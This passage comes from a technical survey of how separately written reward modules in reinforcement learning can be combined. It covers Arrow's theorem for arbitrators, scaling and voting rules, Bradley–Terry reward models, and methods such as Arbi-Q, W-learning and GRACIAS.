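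They picked that setting because the additive agent did badly in it, so the comparison shows how much harm a wrong scale can do, but not how often this would happen with modules from real authors. Some of the additive agent's poor results may also come from its use of separate Q-learning for each module, which can fail even when the scales are right.

Gupta and colleagues searched over many combinations of reward scales and called a combination comparable if the additive agent then did about as well as a single learner trained on the global reward. One can therefore establish comparability in this sense only by assembling the whole agent and scoring it with a global reward, which independent authors don't have.

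Even with scales found this way, the additive agent never learned to play Qbert well. Gupta and colleagues believe that the importance of each module has to change from state to state in that game, which no fixed scale allows. They think a fixed scale works better in the rabbit world because the predator module gives equal value to all moves that don't lead to immediate death. Once its scale is large enough to rule out the fatal moves, the food module's values determine the choice among the rest. But if the predator module's values also reflect later danger, the remaining moves are only approximately equal, and a large enough factor makes the small differences between them outweigh the food module's values. In Simpkins and Isbell's test, a factor of ten was enough to lower the score.

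### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

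$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the judges pick the better answer. The standard version sets $\beta$ to 1. A score difference of 1 then means 73% of judgements favour the first answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

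The formula contains only a difference between scores, so comparisons don't determine the zero point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any prediction. These constants don't affect how a sum of reward models ranks answers to the same prompt, since every answer gets the same addition. They do matter if someone compares scores across prompts, sets a minimum acceptable score, or applies a nonlinear function to the scores before adding them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

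The scale is a more serious problem for sums. Doubling $\beta$ and halving all the scores gives the same probabilities, so the data can't determine both. Setting $\beta$ to 1 fixes the unit by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this convention assumes an answer's perceived quality varies randomly around its score, following a bell-like curve (a Gumbel distribution) of fixed shape. If the judges of one quality are twice as careful as the judges of another, the first reward model's scores will be twice as far apart for the same underlying differences. Skalse and colleagues likewise stress that comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only because of the exact form the errors are assumed to take, and that with many other kinds of error they wouldn't.

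Fitting procedures can affect the scale too. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which ranks attempts by programming agents, fits Bradley–Terry scores with a penalty on large values. The penalty pulls the scores closer together, so their spread depends partly on the penalty's strength, which is unrelated to the quality of the attempts. The method also recentres the scores after each round of fitting, but this is harmless because only their relative values matter later.

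The Bradley–Terry assumption can be partly checked. If 73% of judgements favour answer A over B and 73% favour B over C, then 88% should favour A over C. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), exact scores exist only if the preferences are consistent in this way around every cycle of comparisons. But passing the check doesn't make the scores a good measure of quality. Inattentive judges who systematically favour familiar formats or short answers can still have perfectly consistent preferences, and the reward model then includes that bias in its scores. The check also doesn't show whether two reward models use the same units.

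A single reward model often only has to put answers in the right order, as Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. This is enough for choosing the best of several answers with one model, but adding scores from different models also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 1 and 2.5. B has the higher total, 4.5 to 4. Squaring the first model's scores keeps their order but gives A the higher total, 10 to 6.5.

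All Bradley–Terry models with $\beta = 1$ share a unit, because a score difference of 1 always stands for 73% agreement. But this unit measures how reliably judges can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters. Suppose that 99% of judgements find answer A more polite than B, and 73% find B safer than A. The politeness scores differ by 4.6 and the safety scores by 1.0, so the sum favours A by 3.6. Yet the judges may only have found the difference in politeness easier to recognise, and nobody asked them how much safety they would give up for politeness.

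Wang and colleagues give an example with two desired qualities and a reference answer for each. One answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% of the time on the other. Relative to the references, the first answer scores 2.2 and 2.2, and the second scores 4.6 and −0.2. Each pair adds up to 4.4, so the two answers tie, even though the second loses to the reference more often than it wins on one quality.

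## Why no neutral rule can combine incomparable modules

If separately written rewards have no common scale, it is impossible in general to build an arbitrator that accepts modules in any units, favours none of them and still chooses sensible actions. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) showed this in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* by treating the agent's modules as voters and its actions as candidates, and applying a theorem about elections that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

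### Five demands

Bhat and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume that all of an agent's modules serve the same goal. If their goals differ, an arbitrator can't take it for granted that their values are comparable. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties that one would want from an arbitrator in this situation. Stated precisely enough for the theorem, they are:

- Universality: the rule works for any possible set of modules, whatever values they report.
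- Unanimity: if every module prefers action A to action B, the rule ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks A and B depends only on the modules' values for A and B, and not on their values for any other action.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one module's values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the ranking.
- No dictator: there is no module whose preferences always prevail.

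Simpkins and Isbell state two of these conditions more loosely. They describe independence as a property of each module's preferences, but in the standard definition, which Brandl gives, it is a property of the rule. For scale invariance, they mention only multiplication. The theorem also requires invariance to adding constants, because otherwise a rule that multiplies the modules' values together could satisfy all the conditions when the values are all positive.

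The rule must rank all available actions without cycles, and the agent takes the top-ranked action. No rule meets all five demands when the agent has three or more actions, and the rabbit has four.

A majority vote works with two actions but can fail with three. Suppose three modules rank the actions, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two modules prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

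### Why one module ends up deciding everything

Arrow's voters only rank the candidates. Modules give numbers, but this extra information doesn't help if the numbers of different modules can't be compared. Suppose again that the rabbit can approach the food (A) or retreat (B). FindFood values A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, and AvoidWolf values them at 0.2 and 0.5. By scale invariance, the rule must give the same ranking after we subtract 0.4 from FindFood's values and divide the results by 0.6, which turns them into 1 and 0. We can rescale AvoidWolf's values to 0 and 1 in the same way.

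Now suppose that approaching is deadly and AvoidWolf values it at −1,000 instead of 0.2. Its rescaled values are still 0 and 1. More generally, if a module values A at $x$ and B at $y$, with $x > y$, the transformation

$$Q \;\mapsto\; \frac{x'-y'}{x-y}\,(Q-y) + y'$$

turns these values into any other pair $x' > y'$. Independence forbids the rule to look at other actions for a hint about the scale. All that remains is which of the two actions each module prefers, and the modules are back in the position of Arrow's voters.

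The rest of the proof shows that winning one disagreement leads to winning them all. Suppose that when FindFood prefers A and AvoidWolf prefers B, the rule puts A first. It must then do so every time they disagree about A and B in this way. Add an action C, and let the modules rank the three as follows:

| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindFood | A | B | C |
| AvoidWolf | B | C | A |

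The rule ranks A above B, as before, and B above C, because both modules do, so it must rank A above C. Only FindFood ranks A above C, so the rule also follows FindFood whenever the modules disagree about A and C in this way. Repeating the argument with other rankings extends this to every pair of actions, which makes FindFood a dictator. If the rule had ranked B above A, AvoidWolf would have become the dictator. Declaring A and B tied doesn't help either, because the rule would still rank A above C given the rankings in the table. It would then follow FindFood in every disagreement again, including the one that was supposed to be a tie.

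For more than two modules, call a group decisive if the rule follows it whenever all its members agree. By unanimity, all the modules together are decisive. Split a decisive group into two parts, G and H. Let G rank the actions A, B, C, let H rank them C, A, B, and let all other modules rank them B, C, A. Every module in G and H ranks A above B, so the rule does too. If the rule also ranks A above C, it has followed G against all other modules. If it doesn't, it must rank C above B, and it has followed H against all other modules. So one of the two smaller groups is decisive, and repeated splitting leaves a single decisive module.

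### What a comparison would add

A module's numbers do contain more than a ranking. If FindFood values C at −5, A exceeds C by ten times as much as it exceeds B, and changing the scale or zero point doesn't affect this ratio. Comparing two actions with a third can therefore show how strongly a module prefers one of the two, but independence rules out using this comparison.

Brandl gives an example of what this excludes. One person values three options at 1, 0 and $\alpha$, and another values them at 0, 1 and $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the third option is an excellent compromise, and if it is close to 0, the option is nearly the worst for both people. It seems reasonable to choose it in the first case and reject it in the second. Arrow's condition requires the same ranking in both cases, because each person orders every pair of options the same way in both.

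The economist Amartya Sen showed that limited comparisons between people make more rules possible. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which reviews this research for systems with several agents, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Comparing how well off people are makes it possible to favour whoever is worst off, while adding values requires comparing how much people gain from a change. Kevin Roberts and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gevers worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. Simpkins and Isbell cite Roberts's 1980 paper for the impossibility result.

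Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, concludes that even when both kinds of comparison are available, the possible rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. People may also disagree about the comparisons. If two programmers propose different exchange rates between food and safety, the designer needs a rule for merging their opinions. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, finds that very few such rules satisfy a mild set of conditions. If the opinions compare only levels and differences, one person's comparisons must determine the result. If they compare ratios, with a meaningful zero, they can be combined as a weighted product.

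Several older arbitrators compare modules without adding their values. Gupta and colleagues describe two, and both depend on the scale of the rewards, just as the sum does. Top-Q takes the action with the highest value in any single module. W-learning takes the best action of the module that would lose the most value if its best action were not taken. In the example, both choose A, because FindFood has the higher top value (1.0 against AvoidWolf's 0.5) and the larger possible loss (0.6 against 0.3). If AvoidWolf's author had written all its rewards three times as large, its top value would be 1.5 and its possible loss 0.9, and both arbitrators would choose B.

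### Which agents the theorem concerns

The theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of modules. A designer building one rabbit has only one set, and can add its two modules using weights that suit them. The resulting agent respects unanimity, neither module always wins, and an extra action doesn't change how it ranks the others. It isn't scale-invariant, but it doesn't need to be, because the designer has already aligned the scales. The theorem therefore doesn't count against the successful projects in which one team wrote all the modules.

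Brandl makes the same distinction between theorems. Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums considers a single set of preferences, so it leaves the weights open. Arrow's theorem is about how a rule must behave across different sets of preferences. It applies to any arbitrator that chooses the weights automatically, including for modules that nobody has written yet. Simpkins wanted such an arbitrator for his programming language.

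It also applies only to rules based solely on the modules' values. Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the final choice, and Simpkins and Isbell gave it a reward of its own. They describe this as giving up the ban on dictators, but the new reward could equally be described as supplying the missing comparison from outside.

The agent could instead pick a module at random at each step and let it choose the action. No module would always control the agent, and changing the units would have no effect. But the rabbit would never take a compromise action that neither module ranks first, and it would sometimes approach the wolf simply because FindFood had been picked. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, also warn that random voting has significant problems.

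### An action that nobody chooses

Most proposed rules keep scale invariance and give up independence. A common one rescales each module's values to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest, and then adds them. Other rules divide by the spread of the values, or replace the values with ranks. The table shows how each of these treats the rabbit's choice between A and B, and what happens when a third action becomes available:

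| Available actions | Range 0 to 1 | Scaling by variance | Points for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| C added, worth −5 to FindFood and 0.3 to AvoidWolf | A 1, **B 1.90**, C 0.33 | A −0.25, **B 1.93**, C −1.68 | A 2, **B 3**, C 1 |
| C added, worth 0.6 to FindFood and −5 to AvoidWolf | **A 1.95**, B 1, C 0.33 | **A 1.98**, B −0.30, C −1.68 | **A 3**, B 2, C 1 |

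None of the three rules chooses C, but in each one the choice between A and B depends on C. When each module's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first version of C increases the width of FindFood's original range from 0.6 to 6. The difference between A and B then shrinks from FindFood's whole rescaled range to a tenth of it, and the rule chooses the action that AvoidWolf ranks higher. The second version of C does the same to AvoidWolf's range. C doesn't affect the choice under the plain sum, but the modules' scales do.

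This is especially awkward for safety modules. If one available move is fatal, it sets the bottom of AvoidWolf's scale, and the module's preferences among the remaining moves have very little influence on the choice. The arbitrator still steers the rabbit away from certain death but gives almost no weight to lesser dangers.

The best defence of range scaling is that it follows from a reasonable weakening of independence. Brandl describes a theorem by Dhillon and Mertens (1999), who replaced Arrow's condition with the requirement that adding a redundant alternative must not change how the rule ranks the others. An alternative is redundant if everyone finds it as good as some other available one. In the example, an action worth 0.7 to FindFood and 0.35 to AvoidWolf would be redundant if the agent could also toss a coin between A and B, since the coin toss has the same expected values. The only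 rule that meets Dhillon and Mertens's requirement and a few other conditions is to scale every utility function to the range 0 to 1 and add the results. Brandl extends the theorem to people who disagree about probabilities, and in that case the rule also averages their beliefs.

In these theorems, the range is taken over a fixed set of all possible outcomes. A designer could follow them by fixing each module's worst and best outcomes in advance, so that the actions available at a given moment don't affect the scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) does something similar with whole policies, rescaling each reward function so that its worst policy has a return of 0 and its best has a return of 1. Fixing the scale this way avoids a serious fault of scaling in each state separately, which gives a module full influence even where its values differ by only 0.01. But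 the best and worst policies depend on the world, so moving the rabbit to a more dangerous grid still changes the exchange rate between food and safety.

The theorems also require the rule to treat all parties alike. That is attractive when the parties are people, but a designer may have no reason to think that the gap between the worst and best outcomes matters as much for food as for safety. Brandl shows that without this requirement each party may have its own weight, which somebody then has to choose. Range scaling therefore compares the modules by convention. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about social choice as a whole. It finds that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading, but that current theory is compatible with a broader reading and even lends it some support.

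### Equal influence through equal variance

Ecoffet and Lehman defend scaling by variance for an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. Like a module, each theory has its own reward function. Its weight $C_i$ is the probability that the designer assigns to it. Because the theories' rewards may have no common unit, Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle of "proportional say", under which a theory's influence should depend on its probability and not on the scale chosen for its rewards.

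Their rule first measures how much a theory's action values vary. With $k$ actions, and $\mu_i(s)$ as the average of theory $i$'s values in state $s$, the variance is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The average is over the states that the agent visits. In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

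Because $\sigma_i$ is the same in every state, a module still has more influence in states where its choice of action matters more. AvoidWolf would have little influence while the wolf is far away and all moves are nearly equal, and a lot when the wolf is close. Averaging over states also makes the effect of one extra action smaller than in the table's one-state calculation, but doesn't remove it.

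The philosophers William MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt had argued for equal variance in one-off decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman add their own argument, in which each theory has an equal budget and may choose the scale and zero point of its values. They show that, under certain assumptions, this leads to a form of variance scaling. They train the agent with Sarsa, as in Q-decomposition. Once the variances stop changing, which they did in the experiments, the agent maximises a weighted sum with weights $C_i/\sigma_i$. But the variances depend on which states the agent visits, so the exchange rate between two goals depends partly on the agent's behaviour.

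Ecoffet and Lehman also tried letting each theory use its budget directly to vote for or against actions at every step. This method, which they call Nash voting, is a competitive game and is unrelated to the Nash product discussed below. In their tests, irrelevant alternatives affected it less than they affected variance scaling. But a theory with only a slight preference may use its whole budget on the action it ranks highest, so an action that no theory ranks highest can't win, even if it is a good compromise. A theory also gets no more influence when more is at stake for it, and training often had trouble reaching a stable result.

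Every rule that gives modules equal influence depends on how the designer divides the task. If a programmer splits FindFood into one module for carrots and one for berries, food gets two shares of influence instead of one. Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill, advise first adding up all the comparable theories and then treating the total as a single theory. Doing the same for modules requires knowing which of them already share a scale.

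### Ranked voting

The last column of the table uses the Borda count, in which each voter gives no points to its last choice, one to the next, and so on up to its first choice. Because the Borda count uses only the order of the values and not their sizes, it is scale-invariant but can't distinguish a small loss from a disaster. If AvoidWolf valued approaching at −1,000 instead of 0.2, the votes in the first two rows would be the same.

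Alamdari and colleagues nevertheless think voting suits agents with several reward functions. Because behaviour doesn't reveal a reward function's scale or zero point, they strongly prefer methods that don't depend on either. They let each party rank whole policies, which avoids a separate vote in every state. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The rabbit, with 15,625 states and four actions, has $4^{15625}$ deterministic policies.

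Their solution is to measure volume instead of counting. They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. These lists of frequencies form a many-sided solid, so a policy's rank for one party can be the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies the party likes no better. Adding up a policy's ranks over all parties gives its Borda score. Finding the policy with the highest score is still computationally hard, but Alamdari and colleagues report that standard optimisation software can solve practical cases. The same volumes can define fairness conditions, such as letting any 60% of the parties together veto 60% of the policies.

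The volume of policies that a given policy beats also depends on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B, and a policy takes each half the time. For a party that wants A, this policy is better than half of all policies. If the designer adds a third action that does the same thing as A, the policy is better than only a quarter of them.

Training a reward model on people's comparisons is also a form of ranked voting, though a less visible one. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), when judges disagree, the standard Bradley–Terry method ranks the answers to a prompt by their Borda scores, apart from errors caused by limited data and the form of the model. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a judge prefers it to another answer drawn at random. The order of two good answers can therefore depend on which other answers the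 developers included.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The Nash product keeps independence. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, state it as choosing the option $c$ with the highest value of

$$\prod_i u_i(c)^{b_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the utility for group $i$ and $b_i$ is the group's size or voting power. Multiplying one group's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every option by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Each option's product also depends only on its own utilities, so adding C can't change the order of A and B. In the example, A scores 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2 and B scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. They tie, and they still tie after C becomes available.

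But adding a constant to one module's values can change the rule's choice. If FindFood's values are all higher by 1, A scores 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.4 and B scores 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so B wins. If AvoidWolf's values are higher by 1 instead, A wins by 1.2 to 0.6. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.1 to every one of a module's rewards, which is otherwise harmless, raises its values by 1. Alamdari and colleagues reject the Nash product because of this sensitivity to added constants.

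Negative values cause a further problem, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. An action worth −5 to both modules would score 25, beating an action worth 4 to both, which would score 16. Moore and colleagues avoid this by allowing only utilities of 1 or more.

In bargaining between people, the natural zero point is what each side gets if they fail to agree, since nobody has to accept less. Modules have no such fallback, because the rabbit has to do something at every step. A designer could use the value of standing still as zero, but that is a judgement about both modules, and standing still is not neutral when the rabbit is next to a wolf. Using the value of the worst available action doesn't work either, because the result again depends on C. As in the table, B wins with the first version of C and A wins with the second.

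Defenders of the product point out that it produces fairer compromises than the sum does. Moore and colleagues asked people to choose the best compromise between three health-policy proposals for three groups of equal size. In one case, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
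| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum selects the second proposal, and the product selects the third. When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the product's choice. The rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 scenarios (0.8%) when all outcomes were 1, 51 or 101, but in about 17% when the researchers drew outcomes at random from the whole range. Philosophers have not settled which rule is better, and Moore and colleagues cite Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who prefer the sum because they find the product too conservative.

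The experiment is good evidence that many people want a compromise to be balanced, but it doesn't show that the product can combine incomparable goals. In each scenario, all three groups' outcomes were in the same unit, such as dollars or minutes, and started from the same zero, so participants could see how much each group gained. An arbitrator lacks this information when it receives values from two modules whose authors never agreed on a scale.

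## Replacements for the plain sum

The scaling and voting rules use only the modules' own values. Other replacements for the plain sum also use a reward for the arbitrator, a budget for each module, a limit on some of the components, or the assumption that all the rewards describe one intended goal. Each lets a designer combine modules without putting their rewards on a common scale, or at least makes that scale easier to set, but something still has to determine the trade-off between the goals.

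### Learning which module to obey

In Arbi-Q, the method of Simpkins and Isbell, the arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner. Its actions are the modules. For the rabbit, each time step works as follows:

1. The arbitrator observes the state and picks FindFood or AvoidWolf, usually the one with the higher value in its own table.
2. The chosen module picks its highest-valued move or, now and then during training, a random one, and the rabbit makes that move.
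3. The arbitrator receives a reward of its own and uses Sarsa to update the value of having picked that module in that state.
4. Both modules update their values for the move from their own rewards, including the module that the arbitrator didn't pick.

The arbitrator's reward is 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Simpkins and Isbell explain that the arbitrator learns to use AvoidWolf's action when the wolf is close and FindFood's when the wolf is far away.

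The arbitrator uses only the action a module selects, not its values, so the scale of those values has no effect. In the rescaling test, Arbi-Q's scores were similar with the original and the enlarged rewards, and close to the additive agent's scores with the original ones. Arbi-Q also performed equally well whether the modules ran Sarsa or Q-learning. In the earlier example of an agent that never moves, each module's highest-valued action is to take its own goal, so an agent that always takes one module's highest-valued action can't get stuck.

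The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the arbitrator's reward was the same score the researchers used to compare the agents. The additive agent never received this score, which could have corrected it when the rescaling changed its goal.

A more informative comparison would be with a single learner trained on the score. It would have no modules, so rescaling AvoidWolf could not affect it either. Simpkins and Isbell ran single learners but left them out of the paper because Sprague and Ballard had already shown that GM-Sarsa does better than they do on this problem. That earlier result doesn't show whether Arbi-Q is better than a single learner with the same reward.

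Modules might still save memory or time. If the arbitrator observes the full state, it stores 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 values, and the two modules add 5,000. The total, 36,250, is a little over half of the single learner's 62,500 but about seven times the additive agent's 5,000. With four modules, the arbitrator's table alone would be as large as the single learner's. Gupta and colleagues point out that the published learning curves for the two modular agents, Arbi-Q and GM-Sarsa, have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q was slower by orders of magnitude.

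Arbi-Q also can't compromise, a limitation that Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge. In the first table of the rabbit's moves, it could never choose north.

Arbi-Q does divide the labour. The people who write FindFood and AvoidWolf can choose any scale, and the person who assembles the rabbit writes one further reward for the whole agent. Simpkins and Isbell consider this a small burden. They suggest asking why the rabbit should eat and avoid the wolf at all (to live longer), or imagining the score in a video game. But this global reward contains the whole trade-off, which has only moved from the sum into the arbitrator. The reward is 1 for a meal, 0.5 for an uneventful step and 0 for an encounter with the wolf, so whoever chose these numbers decided that one meal makes up for one death.

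### Obeying the module with the most to lose

W-learning, the older rule of obeying whichever module would otherwise lose the most, doesn't learn from a global reward. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives each module $i$ a number $W_i(s)$ for every state, which estimates this loss. The module with the highest number wins, and the others compare what they expected from their own favourite action $a_i$ with what they got:

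$$W_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(s) + \alpha\Big[\,Q_i(s,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)\big)\Big]$$

The winning module's number stays the same. A module loses nothing when the agent takes the action it proposes, so updating the winner's number would pull it towards zero until another module's number was higher, and the winner would keep changing indefinitely.

Using the values in the table of the rabbit's moves, suppose FindFood starts in the lead and the rabbit goes east. For AvoidWolf, east is worth −0.6 and the best move, west, is worth 0.3, so its number rises towards the difference, 0.9, and it takes the lead. The rabbit now goes west, which is worth 0.2 to FindFood, compared with 0.8 for east. FindFood's number therefore rises only to 0.6, so AvoidWolf keeps the lead and the rabbit keeps going west.

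Humphrys also describes a version that considers every action and picks the one whose worst loss is smallest. The largest loss to either module is 0.9 for east, 0.6 for west and 0.1 for north, so this version picks north, the compromise. It requires all modules to share the same set of actions, and Humphrys didn't test it.

Humphrys was open about the method's need for a common scale. In his main test, a simulated house robot had eight modules, for jobs such as finding dirt, following walls, watching strangers and putting out fires. He notes that if the wall-following module had a reward of 1 and all the others 0.001, the robot would spend its time standing still with a wall in sight. The robot scored as follows on a global reward:

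| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner trained on the global reward | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program | 8.6 |
| W-learning, with each module observing part of the state | 13.4 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.6 |
| W-learning, with the full state | 14.9 |
| Obeying the module with the highest single value | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

Lin's hierarchical Q-learning uses the global reward to learn which module to follow, much as Arbi-Q does. In negotiated W-learning, the modules compute their losses directly from their tables and choose a winner within one time step, after an average of 2.3 rounds. Negotiated W-learning needed 1,440 stored values, while a complete table for the single learner would have had 10.8 million entries.

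The modules' reward sizes came from a search that used the global score, even for the methods that appear to succeed without a global reward (the lower four in the table, except hierarchical Q-learning, and the partial-state version of W-learning). For each method, a genetic algorithm kept a population of 60 combinations for 30 generations and selected those with the highest global score. The best combination for negotiated W-learning gave a reward of 1.00 for dealing with unidentified people and 0.01 for following walls. Humphrys concedes that such a search amounts to finding the global reward again. He used it to make the comparison fair, and suggests that a designer without a global reward could instead watch the robot and use their own judgement to increase the neglected modules' rewards by hand.

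Humphrys didn't test the plain sum, which he expected to do worse. He gives an example with seven modules and two actions. The first action is worth 10 to one module and 3 to each of the other six, and the second is worth 0 to that module and 5 to each of the others. The sum chooses the second action, by 30 to 28, while W-learning chooses the first, because one module would otherwise lose 10. If the values were accurate and the designer wanted the largest total rather than protection for the minority, the sum would be right. His stronger objection is that a sum of separately learned values can make the agent dither and collect nothing, a failure that Laroche and colleagues later analysed as attractors.

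### Weights that depend on the state

Gupta and colleagues combine a learned arbitrator with addition. Their method, GRACIAS, has an arbitrator that gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

The arbitrator learns its weights from the global reward it receives after setting them. Giving every module a weight of 1 reproduces the additive agent, and giving one module a weight of 1 and the rest 0 reproduces Arbi-Q. If AvoidWolf's rewards are ten times too large, the arbitrator can give that module a weight of 0.1, and the rabbit goes north again.

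State-dependent weights can also correct for values that the modules learned separately. In the two-goal example, with a weight of 1 on the first module and $w$ on the second, staying is worth $0.9 + 0.9w$ and taking goal 1 is worth 1, so the agent takes goal 1 if $w$ is below about 0.11. But the arbitrator has to learn these weights by trial and error while the modules' values are still changing. Gupta and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum under standard assumptions if the arbitrator learns much more slowly than the modules.

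GRACIAS did well with badly matched scales in the rabbit world, the racetrack and Qbert, while Arbi-Q was slow and settled on worse policies. The predator in this version of the rabbit world follows the rabbit almost constantly, so a rabbit controlled only by the food module is likely to die, and one controlled only by the predator module doesn't eat. GRACIAS learned even faster when one module had already learned its task, and it still worked when all the modules were ready-made.

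Unlike Simpkins and Isbell, Gupta and colleagues show results for a single learner trained on the global reward. It learned more slowly than GRACIAS but eventually performed about as well, as one would expect if both agents pursue the same goal. The modules help the agent reach that goal faster, but they don't determine how it trades food against safety.

Wolf and Musolesi (2023) note in *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* that both Arbi-Q and GRACIAS assume a global reward. Their own agents use written rules, a database of earlier runs, and policies learned elsewhere as modules. For instance, a rule can set the probability of stepping forward to zero when there is lava ahead. The modules output action probabilities instead of values, so they have no reward scale to align. A selector trained on the task's reward either picks one module at each step or averages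 the modules' probabilities with learned weights. In all four test environments, the averaging agent learned more efficiently than the other agents, and picking one module made training noisier. This supports the case for compromise actions, but the selector still needs a global reward.

### Four bodily needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, make a case for modules that doesn't depend on reuse. Their agent has to keep four internal quantities, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, close to a target of 5. Each quantity starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.004 per step. The four resources that restore them are concentrated in different parts of a grid, so if the agent stays near one resource, the other three quantities run down.

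In the modular agent, each need has its own deep Q-network, and the agent acts on the plain sum of their values. Dulberg and colleagues compared it with a single deep Q-network with the same total number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. Agents usually begin training with many random actions and gradually reduce them. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. With a period of only one step, the modular agent did as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules provide exploration for one another, because when one module determines the action, the others experience actions they would not have selected.

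Halfway through the 30,000 training steps, the researchers fixed one of the four quantities at 20, a level the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three near their targets, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The formulas for the rewards may explain part of this difference. If $d_i$ is the distance of quantity $i$ from its target, a module's reward is the reduction in $d_i^2$, while the single network's reward is the reduction in

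$$\sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

Fixing the fourth quantity at 20 makes $d_4 = 15$. Suppose the agent then brings one of the other quantities from a distance of 1 to its target. That quantity's module receives a reward of 1, but the expression above falls only from 225.002 to 225, so the single network receives about 0.002 and has almost no incentive to look after the other three needs. The squared distances don't add up to the single network's formula, so the two agents had different goals from the start, and the experiment can't separate the effect of modules from the effect of the reward.

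All four needs had the same target, starting level and reward formula, so scale was not a problem here. The experiment therefore supports adding comparable modules but provides little evidence about incomparable ones. Dulberg and colleagues mention an arbitrator that learns to reweight the needs only as future work. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, a later paper pursued the idea of giving separate needs independent sub-agents, which compete to choose the action.

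### Bidding from a fixed budget

*Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) replaces the common scale with a currency. Two policies, each built for its own objective, receive budgets that add up to 1. At every step both bid, and the higher bidder chooses the action and pays its bid to the other, so the total stays at 1. A policy can bid high when its objective urgently requires control, but it then has less to spend later. The budget of a policy that goes without control grows, which prevents either policy from being shut out for good.

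The objectives are conditions that a sequence of moves either satisfies or doesn't, such as "reach the food", so reward sizes play no role. A policy can guarantee its objective, whatever the other policy does, if its budget is above a threshold. The threshold is 0 in states where the policy has already succeeded and 1 in states where it can no longer succeed. In the theory of these bidding games, the threshold in any other state is the average of the highest and lowest thresholds among the possible next states.

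Suppose the rabbit can step from cell X either to the food or to cell Y, and from Y either to the food or into a pit it can't escape. FindFood's threshold is then (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 in Y and (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 in X. With a budget of 0.3 in X, FindFood bids 0.25. If it wins, the rabbit eats. If the other policy bids more, that policy pays FindFood more than 0.25, so FindFood has over 0.55 in Y, which is enough to win the bidding there and reach the food.

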